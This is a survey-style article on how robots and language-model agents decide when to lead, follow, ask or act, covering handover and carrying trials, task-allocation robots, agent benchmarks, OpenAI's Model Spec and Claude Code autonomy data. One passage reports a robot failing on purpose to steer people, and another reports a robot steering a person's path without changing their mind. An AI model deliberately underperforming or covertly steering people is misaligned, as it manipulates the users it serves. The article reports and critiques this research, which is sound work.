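In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a program on these sessions to replace the operator. It used the person's posture to predict when the operator would send the robot over, hold out the basket and withdraw it. On recordings of people it had not trained on, it was about 98% accurate for all three decisions.

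The program did much worse with 20 new people. An observer rated 37% of its handovers as bad and 46% as good. The operator, rating their own work in the earlier sessions, had judged 6% bad and 70% good. The new participants gave the program 3.5 out of 5 for both fluency and trust, while the earlier group had given the operator-controlled robot 3.9 for fluency and 4.1 for trust. Six of the new participants said that they had felt rushed or that the robot had seemed impatient at times.

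One common error was to mistake a gluing or painting movement for a signal and approach too early. Another came at the end of a handover, when the program stopped monitoring the person once it had decided to withdraw the basket, so the robot couldn't respond if they wanted to give something back. At 98% accuracy, a robot that checked for signals ten times a second would still make a mistake every five seconds on average.

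The operator saw the objects on the desk, followed the work's progress and adjusted to each person over the hour, while the program relied only on posture and treated everyone alike. Its poor results are therefore evidence that a robot needs to understand the task well to act first, not that it should always wait for a signal.

### What a few seconds can show about a longer task

Because a handover takes seconds, researchers can repeat it many times and see how people adjust. In the trial by Käppler and colleagues, the average time between touching the cup and getting it free fell by more than 40% with both robots from the first ten handovers to the next ten. A trial with only a few handovers would have mostly measured people's unfamiliarity with the robot.

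Handovers are also useful for studying pressure on the person, which a shared score like Overcooked's can miss. The dish-rack trial shows that a robot can speed up a team while making the work less pleasant. But, like the short Overcooked games, it can't show how people would feel about the proactive robot after a full working day.

Short trials show even less about who chooses the plan. In most of them, the researchers had already decided what the robot would hand over and what the person would do with it. Robots that choose when to help in an assembly task have more influence over the plan. The crafting assistant also had more influence, because it brought materials in a fixed order. Three people said getting the wooden pieces one at a time had guided them through an unfamiliar job, and nine said the order of the paints had influenced their design. A robot like this can wait for the person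 at every handover and still lead the work through the order in which it brings materials. Six of the 20 participants wanted to be able to choose the objects and their order themselves.

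## Robots that carry loads and share out tasks with people

When a person and a robot carry a table out of a room, they have to turn it the same way or it doesn't move. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of this task in which the robot can leave the room facing the door or facing away from it. Facing the door is better because it gives the robot's sensors a clear view of the exit, but a person who doesn't know this may start turning the table the other way. In pilot studies, people lost trust in a robot that never gave way and were hesitant to work with it again.

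### Estimating whether a person will adapt

Nikolaidis and colleagues propose a robot that insists on its plan only while the person seems likely to adopt it. The robot relies on their bounded-memory adaptation model, in which the person follows one plan at a time, such as turning the table clockwise. If the robot follows a different plan, the person switches to it at the next step with probability α, their adaptability, and otherwise keeps to their own. "Bounded memory" means that the person judges what the robot is doing from only its last few moves. Unlike Stone and colleagues' best-response teammate, this person doesn't have to know which plan is better.

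The robot doesn't know α, so it has to estimate it from the person's reactions. Suppose it begins by treating five values as equally likely. After each refusal, it multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α, the chance that such a person would have refused, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| Refusals so far | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
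| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 0.12 |

Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the better direction 20 points and the worse one 15, and reduced the value of the points by 10% for each step of delay. To see what follows, suppose the robot can tell whether the person has switched before it moves again. Giving way now is worth 15. Insisting for one more step, and then giving way if the person refuses, is worth

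0.9 × (20a + 15(1 − a)) = 13.5 + 4.5a,

where a is the average in the last column. This is more than 15 when a is above one third. The robot therefore insists at first, when a is 0.5, and gives way after one refusal, when a has fallen to 0.25. If each step of delay took away only 1% of the value, the same robot would hold out until the eighth refusal. How long the robot argues depends heavily on how much its designer thinks a delay matters.

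### When only the robot can move the arm

When a person and a robot carry a table together, a stubborn person can block the robot, so the robot has to take the person's choices into account to finish. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, studied a task in which a person uses a joystick to tell a robot arm which of two bottles to pick up. Here the person can't block the robot, because the joystick only sends requests. A robot that maximised only the task score would ignore them and go straight to the better bottle.

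The researchers therefore penalized disagreement. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and the robot lost 0.32 points for every step in which it clearly headed for a different bottle from the person's. Three such steps lose 0.96 points, slightly less than the 1 point gained by choosing the better bottle, but four lose 1.28. The penalty is smaller when the robot's intention is unclear, falling to 0.16 per step if the person thinks the arm is equally likely to be going to either bottle. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes how the arm may begin by moving straight ahead, between the bottles, and watch whether the person keeps pushing the joystick to one side.

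This doesn't always protect a stubborn person. Some simulated users who would never have switched began by pushing the joystick forward. By the time the robot had worked out that they were stubborn, it was already close to the better bottle, and it carried on.

In the trial, 51 people each cleared the table three times. They chose which bottle the robot should take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice. One robot always went to the better bottle, one always helped the person reach their own choice, and one used the adaptation model. With the adaptation model, 12 of 16 people switched to the better bottle at least once, and 9 did so on their last attempt. With the robot that always helped, 15 of 17 kept to their own choice every time. People rated their trust in the robot with the adaptation model at 3.94 out of 5 on average. This was significantly higher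 than their trust in the robot that always went to the better bottle, and not significantly different from their trust in the robot that always helped.

The gain in performance is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers scored how often the pair reached the bottle they had designated, so the robot that never gave way got a perfect score by definition. The designated bottle stood in for one that was, for example, heavier, and people had little reason to care which went first. They might resist the robot for longer if the choice mattered to them.

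The trust results also have weaknesses. With 16 or 17 people in each group, a moderate loss of trust could easily have gone undetected. The researchers also told people in the two groups with adaptive robots that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They describe no such warning for the third group, so surprise may explain some of the distrust of the robot that never gave way. However, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* reports the same pattern in carrying tasks and in social navigation, where robots that used the model outperformed robots that only followed, with similar trust.

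The same overview describes a more devious way to lead. If people learn from results which action is best, the robot can fail on purpose to show them that their plan doesn't work.

### Asking aloud

Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues let the table-carrying robot speak as well as turn the table. It could give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", or claim to know best. They modelled a person's willingness to obey a command separately from the person's adaptability, because someone who resists a tug on the table might still respond to words. At each step, the robot chose between turning the table and speaking, so anyone who gave way after the first disagreement never heard it speak.

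The researchers tested this online with 151 people, who watched videos and clicked buttons to turn the table. The table started slightly turned towards the worse position, to tempt people to choose it.

| What the robot could do | People who switched to its direction |
|---|---|
| Turn the table | 60% |
| Turn the table or say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Turn the table or give a command | 100% |

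The command had a clear effect. When the robot claimed to know best, 79% of people switched, compared with 60% when it was silent, but the difference was not statistically significant. People trusted the robot that gave commands as much as the silent one, to within half a point on a five-point scale, but the researchers couldn't establish this for the robot that claimed to know best. Some people doubted the claim, and one wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up, the robot dropped the "I think" from its claim, and 90% switched. This was not a significant improvement on 79%, and people seemed no more inclined to believe the robot.

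The robot's claim gives no reason for its actions, although Nikolaidis and colleagues describe it as telling people why the robot acts as it does. The robot actually needed to see the door, and a person could have checked this by looking. Some people who heard commands worked this out themselves, and one suggested that "it wanted to see the doorway". The researchers contrast their result with a driving study in which drivers did better when the car told them about an obstacle ahead than when it told them only what it was doing. Drivers can see the obstacle for themselves. The trial is therefore evidence against asking people to trust the robot without being given a reason, but it didn't test a proper explanation.

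The trial also did not test how the robot responds to a real person who refuses to adapt, because everyone who worked with that robot ended up adapting. In simulation, the robot did give way to someone who ignored its commands. Clicking a button is much easier than reversing a heavy table, so the 100% adaptation rate may not hold when people move a real one.

### When the person runs out of patience

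The adaptation model treats a person's adaptability as fixed for the whole task. But someone might go along with a robot for a while and then lose patience. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, modelled this for a pair carrying an object through gaps between obstacles. The person's stubbornness at step k is

φ(k) = φ(0) × exp(g(k)/η),

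where g(k) is accumulated discomfort and η is tolerance. At each step, g grows by the estimated probability that the person would have preferred a different path. The robot leads while φ is at most 1. After that, it follows until the end.

Suppose that φ starts at 0.5 and there is an 80% chance at every step that the person would rather go another way. A person with a tolerance of 5 takes over after five steps, and one with a tolerance of 15 after thirteen. The robot also becomes more accommodating before it hands over. While it leads, it chooses the path with the lowest value of

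(1 − φ) × its own cost + φ × the person's estimated cost,

so the person's view of distance and risk counts for more as their patience runs down.

To estimate people's tolerance for being led, Mahmud and colleagues showed 20 people videos of a robot leading and asked when they would stop following. They then simulated three people with different levels of tolerance. In one layout, the robot preferred one gap and the person another. The least tolerant person took over early and went through their preferred gap, and the cost was about 3% lower than if the person had led throughout. The other two took over at steps 42 and 66. By then, the pair had come so far that the person also preferred the robot's gap, and the cost was about 22% lower.

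The robot led the person to a place from which their own path no longer made sense, without changing their mind about the original choice. That is reasonable if the robot is right about the risks, but the person might feel tricked if they noticed. The study also measured the improvement in simulation, using the robot's own formula for distance and collision risk, and nobody in it carried anything.

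A robot can also lead without a load. *LeadVLA* (2026) trains a robot to guide a person along a given route. The robot keeps to the route but adapts its pace and small movements to the person behind it. It therefore leads on where to go and follows on how fast, whereas the robots in most handover trials could choose little except the pace. The *LeadVLA* robot succeeded more often than the other robot systems in the same tests, and it worked in unfamiliar real places without further training. It did worse when it faced obstructions, several people and uncertainty about whom or what an instruction referred to, all at once, and it did much worse than human guides. It also doesn't communicate much. The researchers suggest that a more natural guide could turn towards a follower who has stopped, gesture or say something before moving on.

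### Help on request, when needed or whenever possible

Many shared jobs consist of separate tasks, and the robot has to decide when to do one. Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016), in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, had 18 people arrange objects on a food tray with a two-armed robot. Each person tried three versions. In one, the robot moved an object only when the person said, "Robot, can you help me?" In another, it helped when the next stage of the job took longer than expected. In the third, it helped whenever it could without getting in the person's way.

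The robot that waited for signs of trouble rarely did more than the one move it always had to make, because one object was out of the person's reach. It averaged 1.2 moves on the four-object tray and 1.6 on the six-object tray. The robot that helped whenever possible averaged 2.2 and 3.0, about half the work. When people could ask for help, they also gave the robot about half the work, but they had to wait while it responded, and both trays took significantly longer than with the robot that helped whenever possible.

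Thirteen of the 18 people most liked the robot that helped whenever it could, four preferred to ask for help, and one preferred the robot that waited for trouble. Fourteen ranked that last robot lowest, and some called it "lazy" or "hesitant". People were therefore happy to let a robot that did its share control the timing, but they would rather control the timing themselves if the robot was going to do as little as possible.

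This seems to conflict with the dish-rack trial, where people felt pressured by a robot that fetched the next dish early, but the tray robot put things down itself, so nobody had to take anything from its hand. The procedure also gave the robot chances to act, because people had to record each step on a tablet. This was partly to give it time to detect what had changed, and many people did the recording while it was moving. In a job without such pauses, a slow robot that helps whenever it can might get in the way more often.

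A robot can also take the initiative in adapting to the person. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), one robot predicted people's goals from their movements and changed its plan to suit them. People preferred it to a robot that only reacted to what they had done, and they trusted it more. Their least favorite was a robot that never adapted.

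For longer jobs, the robot may need to learn in advance what a person wants. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a training method in which the person and the robot swap roles in a virtual version of the task. The robot watches how the person does their own part, and it learns what they would like it to do by watching them do the robot's part. This training made teams more fluent and increased people's trust in the robot.

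### Who should hand out the tasks

In the tray trial, the versions of the robot differed only in when they helped. A robot could also decide who does what. According to Baraglia and colleagues, Gombolay and colleagues studied this kind of authority in 2014 and found that people were willing to let the robot plan the work because it made the team more efficient.

Other experiments suggest that people also value having some choice in their tasks. *Task Selection and Planning in Human-Robot Collaborative Processes* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues, 2022) cites two. In Tausch and Kluge's experiment, a manager, the robot or the participants assigned the tasks. In Gombolay and colleagues' experiment, the assignment took account of which kinds of task people preferred. In both, people viewed the collaboration more favourably when they had some choice. These findings are compatible with the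 earlier one, since a person may accept a robot's plan for its efficiency and still enjoy the work more when given a choice.

Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues therefore designed a robot that leads or follows depending on what the person wants and how well they are doing. They were encouraged by an online experiment comparing simulated robots that put the person's aims first, put their own first, or balanced the two. According to Noormohammadi-Asl's thesis, *Preference and Performance-Based Adaptive Task Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration*, the balancing robot maintained the team's performance without making people think less of the robot or the collaboration. But the experiment assigned each person a strategy at random, whether or not it suited them.

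### A robot that can take back the lead

The researchers designed a task for the new robot in which it and a person fill 20 numbered spots with coloured blocks. The person first has a short time to memorise the pattern. The robot remembers it perfectly but moves more slowly. Either can choose their own next block or assign one to the other.

The robot keeps two running estimates. The first, p_f, is how much the person wants to follow, based on whether they hand out tasks and take up the ones the robot offers. The second, p_e, is how likely the person is to make a mistake. Wrong blocks raise it, and correct ones lower it, but only if the person chose them without the robot's help. The robot starts with an average p_f of 0.8, so it leads unless the person shows that they would rather lead.

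It then shares out the remaining tasks. Leaving aside an extra charge for taking back a task that it has already assigned, the cost of assigning a task to the person is

p_f × t_h + (1 − p_f) × c_f,

and the cost of the robot's doing it is

t_r + p_e × c_e.

Here t_h and t_r are the times that the person and the robot need, c_f is a penalty for giving orders to someone who wants to lead, and c_e is a penalty for leaving an error-prone person without instructions. The robot divides the tasks to make the larger of the two partners' total costs as small as possible. It then puts the tasks in the order that finishes the job soonest, including time to correct any mistakes, and repeats the process whenever it needs a new plan.

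An example shows how the lead can pass between the robot and the person. Suppose a task takes the person 10 seconds and the robot 20, and that c_f is 40 and c_e is 30. If p_f is 0.8 and p_e is 0.1, the expected cost is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 if the robot assigns the task to the person and 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 23 if it does the task itself. The robot therefore tells the person which block to place. If the person turns out to want to lead and p_f falls to 0.2, the expected cost of assigning the task rises to 34, so the robot does it itself. If the person then makes so many mistakes that p_e rises to 0.6, the expected cost of the robot doing the task rises to 38, so it goes back to giving instructions even though the person still wants to lead.

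*Human Leading or Following Preferences* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues, 2024) tested the robot with 48 people, nearly all of them students. Each did one pattern alone and then three with the robot, assigning tasks on a tablet. To make mistakes matter, the researchers falsely told them that each misplaced block would cost a dollar.

In interviews afterwards, 17 people said they preferred to lead and another 20 leaned that way. Only seven leaned towards following, and four fitted neither description. But on the hardest pattern, people chose significantly fewer blocks for themselves and left more of the decisions to the robot. One person said of the division of labour, "Mentally, it can compensate for me, but physically, I can compensate for it".

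People's trust in the robot and their confidence in themselves grew over the session. They also found the work less mentally demanding and less frustrating than working alone. The study didn't include a non-adapting robot for comparison, so these results don't show that adapting to each person helped. Any partner with a perfect memory would have made the task easier. Everyone also worked alone first, so practice could account for part of the improvement.

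The tablet also made it awkward to refuse the robot, because people had to accept a task before they could turn it down by marking the block as returned. The researchers designed it this way to make it easier for the robot to take back the lead. Some people may have accepted the robot's choices because refusing was a nuisance, so the number of accepted tasks is a poor measure of how willingly they followed.

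### Where preference and performance pull apart

Before the trial with participants, Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to Human Preferences to Lead or Follow in Human-Robot Collaboration*, checked the system by having a researcher act out four kinds of partner, once each:

| Person's behaviour | Person's wrong actions | Tasks the robot assigned | Tasks the person assigned | Minutes taken |
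|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, accurate | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7.65 |
| Follows, inaccurate | 2 | 11 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Leads, accurate | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11.1 |
| Leads, inaccurate | 8 | 12 | 7 | 13.1 |

The accurate leader made no mistakes, but the job took 45% longer than with the accurate follower. The leader kept giving the slow robot the blue blocks, which were far away from both of them, so the robot travelled 76 metres instead of 36. The robot didn't take back the lead, because it judged the person's performance by wrong blocks and this person placed none. Someone can know exactly what has to be done and still divide the work badly. Each kind of run was done only once, with a researcher acting the person's part, so the table illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

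The 2022 simulations also show that letting people lead can slow the team down. The researchers compared the adaptive robot with one that planned only for speed, ignoring people's preferences and mistakes. With simulated people who liked to lead and seldom made mistakes, the adaptive robot took 149 seconds on average and the other took 141. With people who liked to lead but made many mistakes, the adaptive robot took 172 seconds and the other took 200. Adapting therefore saved time only with people who made many mistakes.

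In warehouses, whether the person or the robot should lead may depend on whether productivity or accuracy matters more. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues cite an experiment in which people and robots collected orders together. The teams were more productive when the person led and more accurate when the robot did. The robotics company 6 River Systems, by contrast, contends that workers are slower when they set their own pace, though it sells robots that direct workers.

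Whether a robot should give up some speed so that a person can lead depends on what the work is for. Losing eight seconds may be acceptable in a workshop where people stay for years, but not in an emergency. The penalty c_f sets this trade-off in Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues' robot, and the 0.32 points for each step of disagreement set it in Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot arm. The designers chose both numbers, and the people who worked with the robots could not change them.

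## Language-model agents: when they act, ask or hand over

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools such as a calendar or a code editor. The user can tell it to ask first, or to stop asking and proceed, which the people who worked with the robots could not do. The agent can also describe its plan before starting instead of probing.

An agent that can talk has more options than following or leading through its actions. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists four: stay silent, ask, assist or act. Suppose an airline cancels a user's flight while the user is in a meeting. The agent could wait, ask whether the user still needs to travel, draft a new booking for approval, or buy the ticket. When two partners share a task, the agent can also hand the next move to the person, with or without a recommendation.

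By Tang and colleagues' definition, an agent takes the initiative only when it chooses something that its instructions left open. A program that gives a reminder at noon is not taking the initiative, even though it speaks first, if the user chose the time and the message. Tang and colleagues also separate what the user probably wants from what the user has permitted. For example, an agent may be almost sure that the user wants a new ticket but still not have permission to buy it.

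### Who should move in the maze

In Li and colleagues' maze game, only one avatar has to reach the target, and the model decides each turn whether to move its own or hand the move to the person. The model can see the whole maze, while the person sees only the area around their own avatar.

The researchers controlled which partner had the advantage by changing the starting positions. In a third of the games, both avatars began five moves from the target. In another third, the person's avatar began seven moves away and the model's five, and in the rest these distances were reversed. To finish quickly, the pair should keep moving the closer avatar. The models had to work out the distances from a list of the maze's passages.

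Li and colleagues first had each model solve 50 mazes alone, because how often a model involves the person does not show whether it chooses well. A model may seldom involve the person because it does not need help or because it is ignoring a better-placed partner, and it may often do so because it is using its partner well or because it cannot solve the maze. The table gives the solo results, followed by how often each model involved the person in the first move of a shared game.

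| Model | Solo mazes finished | Model closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models involved the person mainly when the person was closer. Li and colleagues measure this selectivity as the share of first moves a model made itself when the person was not closer, minus the share when the person was. GPT 5.6 Sol's selectivity is 100 − 17.5 = 82.5 points, and Command R's is (70 + 45)/2 − 57.5 = 0. A model that involved the person at random in 27.5% of first moves, GPT 5.6 Sol's overall rate, would have a selectivity of zero.

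When the able models wrongly moved first, they lost few turns. In the games where the person was closer, Qwen 3.8 27B averaged 5.18 turns, and the minimum was five. Wasting one turn in 17.5% of games would give about the same average.

No model opened by handing over the move without a recommendation. This was sensible for the able models, because they could see the whole maze and the person couldn't, so it need not indicate reluctance to give up control. Command R had less reason to give advice. The directions it chose, for itself or for the person, led towards the target only 39% to 47% of the time, yet it attached a recommendation to almost every move it handed over. Even when the person started closer, its team finished only 45% of games.

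The four human players were co-authors of the paper, so they knew what the study was about. Each also played 120 games based on the same ten maze settings, so they may have remembered routes that their limited view was supposed to hide. The teams' completion rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary users, and the study can't show how such users would respond to a model's advice.

The first moves are less open to this objection, because the model chose them before the player had done anything. But that also means the 40 first moves behind each percentage cover only ten different situations, one per maze, each attempted four times. The instructions also called the partner a "teammate" and never mentioned that it was a person. The experiment is good evidence that three models could recognise the better-placed avatar in a small maze, but much weaker evidence that they would recognise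 a person's strengths in a job where nobody can count the steps. Because it included only one weak model, it also can't establish that more capable models are generally more selective.

Li and colleagues also mention Collaborative Gym, which Shao, Samuel and colleagues published in 2026. It examines initiative and control as well as the quality of the final result.

### Proposals to a simulated user

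Unlike the models in the maze, which knew the goal, an assistant on someone's phone often has to guess it. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user with a half-finished shopping list whose roommate texts that they are out of soap. A proactive assistant offers to add soap to the list, while a reactive one waits for a request.

Their test has 143 tasks of this kind, and a second language model plays the user. The simulated user has to move through the phone's apps one screen at a time, as a person would. The assistant watches and can read everything in the apps, but it can't change anything until the user accepts a proposal. Each task lasts at most ten turns. The proposal rate is the share of turns in which the assistant proposes something.

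| Assistant | Proposal rate | Proposals accepted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.5% | 71.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 58.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is more useful for comparing their behavior than for judging what current models can do. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash completed the same share of tasks, but Claude made a third fewer proposals. GPT-5 made more than twice as many proposals as Claude and completed fewer tasks. The simulated user accepted most of Qwen's proposals, but Qwen often failed to carry them out, so choosing what to propose and carrying it out are separate abilities.

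Some proposals came too early. For example, the assistant might have read a whole email and offered to schedule a meeting when the user had seen only the subject line. The simulated user often ignored such an offer and opened the email first. This happened with 18% of Claude's proposals and 75% of Gemma's. Most of these proposals were still unanswered when the ten turns ran out, so the user might have accepted more of them with more time.

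Nathani and colleagues also repeated 50 of the tasks with different models playing the user. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of proposals accepted and the second is the share of tasks completed:

| Assistant | User: GPT-5-mini | User: Claude 4.5 Sonnet | User: Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.8% / 45.5% | 49.5% / 26.0% | 80.0% / 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% / 37.0% | 34.7% / 25.0% | 77.0% / 36.5% |
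| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% / 35.0% | 32.9% / 26.0% | 74.6% / 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6% / 20.0% | 23.9% / 13.5% | 76.4% / 11.5% |

Changing the user moved each assistant's acceptance rate by between 30 and 53 points, while the best and worst assistants were only 18 points apart with GPT-5-mini as the user. Nathani and colleagues conclude that the assistants keep the same order whichever model plays the user. That is nearly true for acceptance, but not for tasks completed, where Claude leads Gemini 3 Flash by about ten points with one user, ties with it with another and trails it by eight with the third. As in Overcooked, the score depends on both partners, so a test with one simulated user can't show which assistant is better with people.

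Even an accepted proposal may not have been worth making. Tang and colleagues argue that a proposal should be compared with what would have happened if the agent had stayed silent. Proposing "soap" for the shopping list saves a few seconds if the user was about to write it anyway and another trip to the shop if they would have forgotten it, but both count as one accepted proposal.

### What to ask and what to look up

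An agent that needs more information may ask the wrong party for it. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to change the boots in an order to size 8. The customer gives a name and ZIP code but doesn't have the order number or remember the email address. One agent asked for these sixteen times and never changed the boots. A better agent used the name and ZIP code to find the account, looked up the order there, and then found size-8 boots in the same material.

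Levy and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can seek information that nobody has asked for. The search is "horizontal" if the request already points to the information, as when the agent looks up an account. It is "vertical" if the agent can identify what to look up only after an earlier search, as when it has to find the account before it can identify the order.

They trained a small model to do both, using questions that require several linked facts. To find the birthplace of a book's author, for example, the model first has to find out who wrote the book. The researchers paused the model partway through a task, had it try eight different searches, and let it finish the task from each one. They then trained it to prefer the searches that led to more of the necessary facts. On the benchmark with the longest chains of linked facts, the trained model found 89.5% of the necessary facts,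 while the same model without this training found 78.3% with the same number of searches.

The researchers then used the trained model in a customer-service agent, with another model playing the customer. On the retail tasks, training raised the success rate from 12–13% to 32–34%, and the agent asked slightly fewer questions. A model fifteen times larger succeeded in 17–19% of tasks, and its customers had to send between one and two more follow-up messages per conversation. There were only 25 retail tasks, and real customers might respond differently, but the success rate more than doubled under both versions of the instructions the researchers tried.

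Counting an agent's questions is a poor way to measure deference, because only some questions leave a decision to the customer. Asking which size they want does, but asking for an order number the agent could have found itself only gives them more work.

Teaching the model when to stop was harder. In one set of tests, the fully trained model stopped 43% of the time once it had all the facts, compared with 15% for the untrained one. A version that only imitated good decisions stopped 95% of the time once it had everything, but it also stopped too soon more often. People often disagree about which question is better to ask. Two human raters who compared pairs of possible questions agreed on the better one in only 68% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

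### What developers ask of their models

There is no agreed standard for when an agent should ask or act, so much depends on the developer's own rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that the company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. The models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI reasoned that if its models used the company's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be settling moral questions for a great many people.

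The October 2026 version of the Model Spec gives more guidance for situations that the instructions do not cover. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in these situations, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI organised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the chain of command remains and that a new part explains how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what someone wants.

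Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix one bug, and the agent finds another in the same file. An agent that considers the user's intentions as well as the literal request would infer that the user probably cares about the second bug too. To support the user's agency, it would then take the initiative to report the bug but let the user decide what to do about it.

Few people would object to that answer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that too many of OpenAI's new examples have similarly obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He considers the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully meet the new standard, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news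 story based on a Reuters report.

### Coding agents in everyday use

The AI company Anthropic trains its model Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and has published data on how often Claude does so in Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts a turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

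On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons for each:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
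| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When Claude Code offers a choice between approaches, the user picks from options the agent has selected. A user who doesn't know of an approach the agent left out may never consider it, so the agent has some influence over the plan even when it defers. In some cases where users interrupt for the most common reason, the agent may have lacked something it should have asked about.

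These figures measure how often the agent asked, not whether its questions were useful. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also sorted the reasons into categories, and Anthropic's researchers could not check the categories against the underlying sessions because they could not read them, for privacy reasons.

New users let the agent run without approving any individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt.

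Anthropic's own staff also stepped in less between August and December 2025. Their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that agents can handle more independence than people usually give them. But the models were also improving, and a better model would succeed more often and need less correction.

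Users treat an agent's plan differently from its request to run a single command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of plans. Many users probably approve commands out of habit, although commands are also more likely to be routine. Habitual approval counts as permission in Tang and colleagues' sense, but it reveals little about what the user wants. An agent would make better use of the user's attention if it saved its questions for the plan.

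In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests for approval by default with an automated check that blocks risky actions. The user still decides what the job is but no longer has to approve each step.

Most of these records concern what an agent does after someone has given it a job. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) distinguish autonomy, the ability to work without supervision, from proactivity, the ability to decide whether and when to start without a request. They examined public information about five widely used coding agents, several of which can start work on a schedule or when a set event occurs. They found no documentation that any of the five calculates how much an interruption would disrupt a developer, or treats staying silent as a deliberate choice. The agents may have undocumented features, but nothing public suggests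 that they apply Horvitz's rule for when to act.

Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug. If a useful suggestion would save 30 minutes and any interruption takes 10 minutes to recover from, the agent should speak up only if the suggestion has more than a one-in-three chance of being useful. In another study they cite, a coding tool learned from developers' responses how long to delay its suggestions, and developers then accepted 18.6% of them, up from 4.9%.

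Users could also set such limits themselves. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjustable levels of initiative and "interruption budgets".

### How users' choices distort the records

Anthropic's figures come from people who chose to use Claude Code and decided what to use it for and whether to continue. This makes it hard to tell whether experience changes how people work with an agent.

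Suppose 100 people start using an agent. Fifty of them approve every action, and the other fifty let the agent run freely in 40% of their sessions, so the average is 20%. If the cautious fifty give up after a few weeks, the average among those who remain is 40%. This matches the rise Anthropic found, even though nobody has come to trust the agent more.

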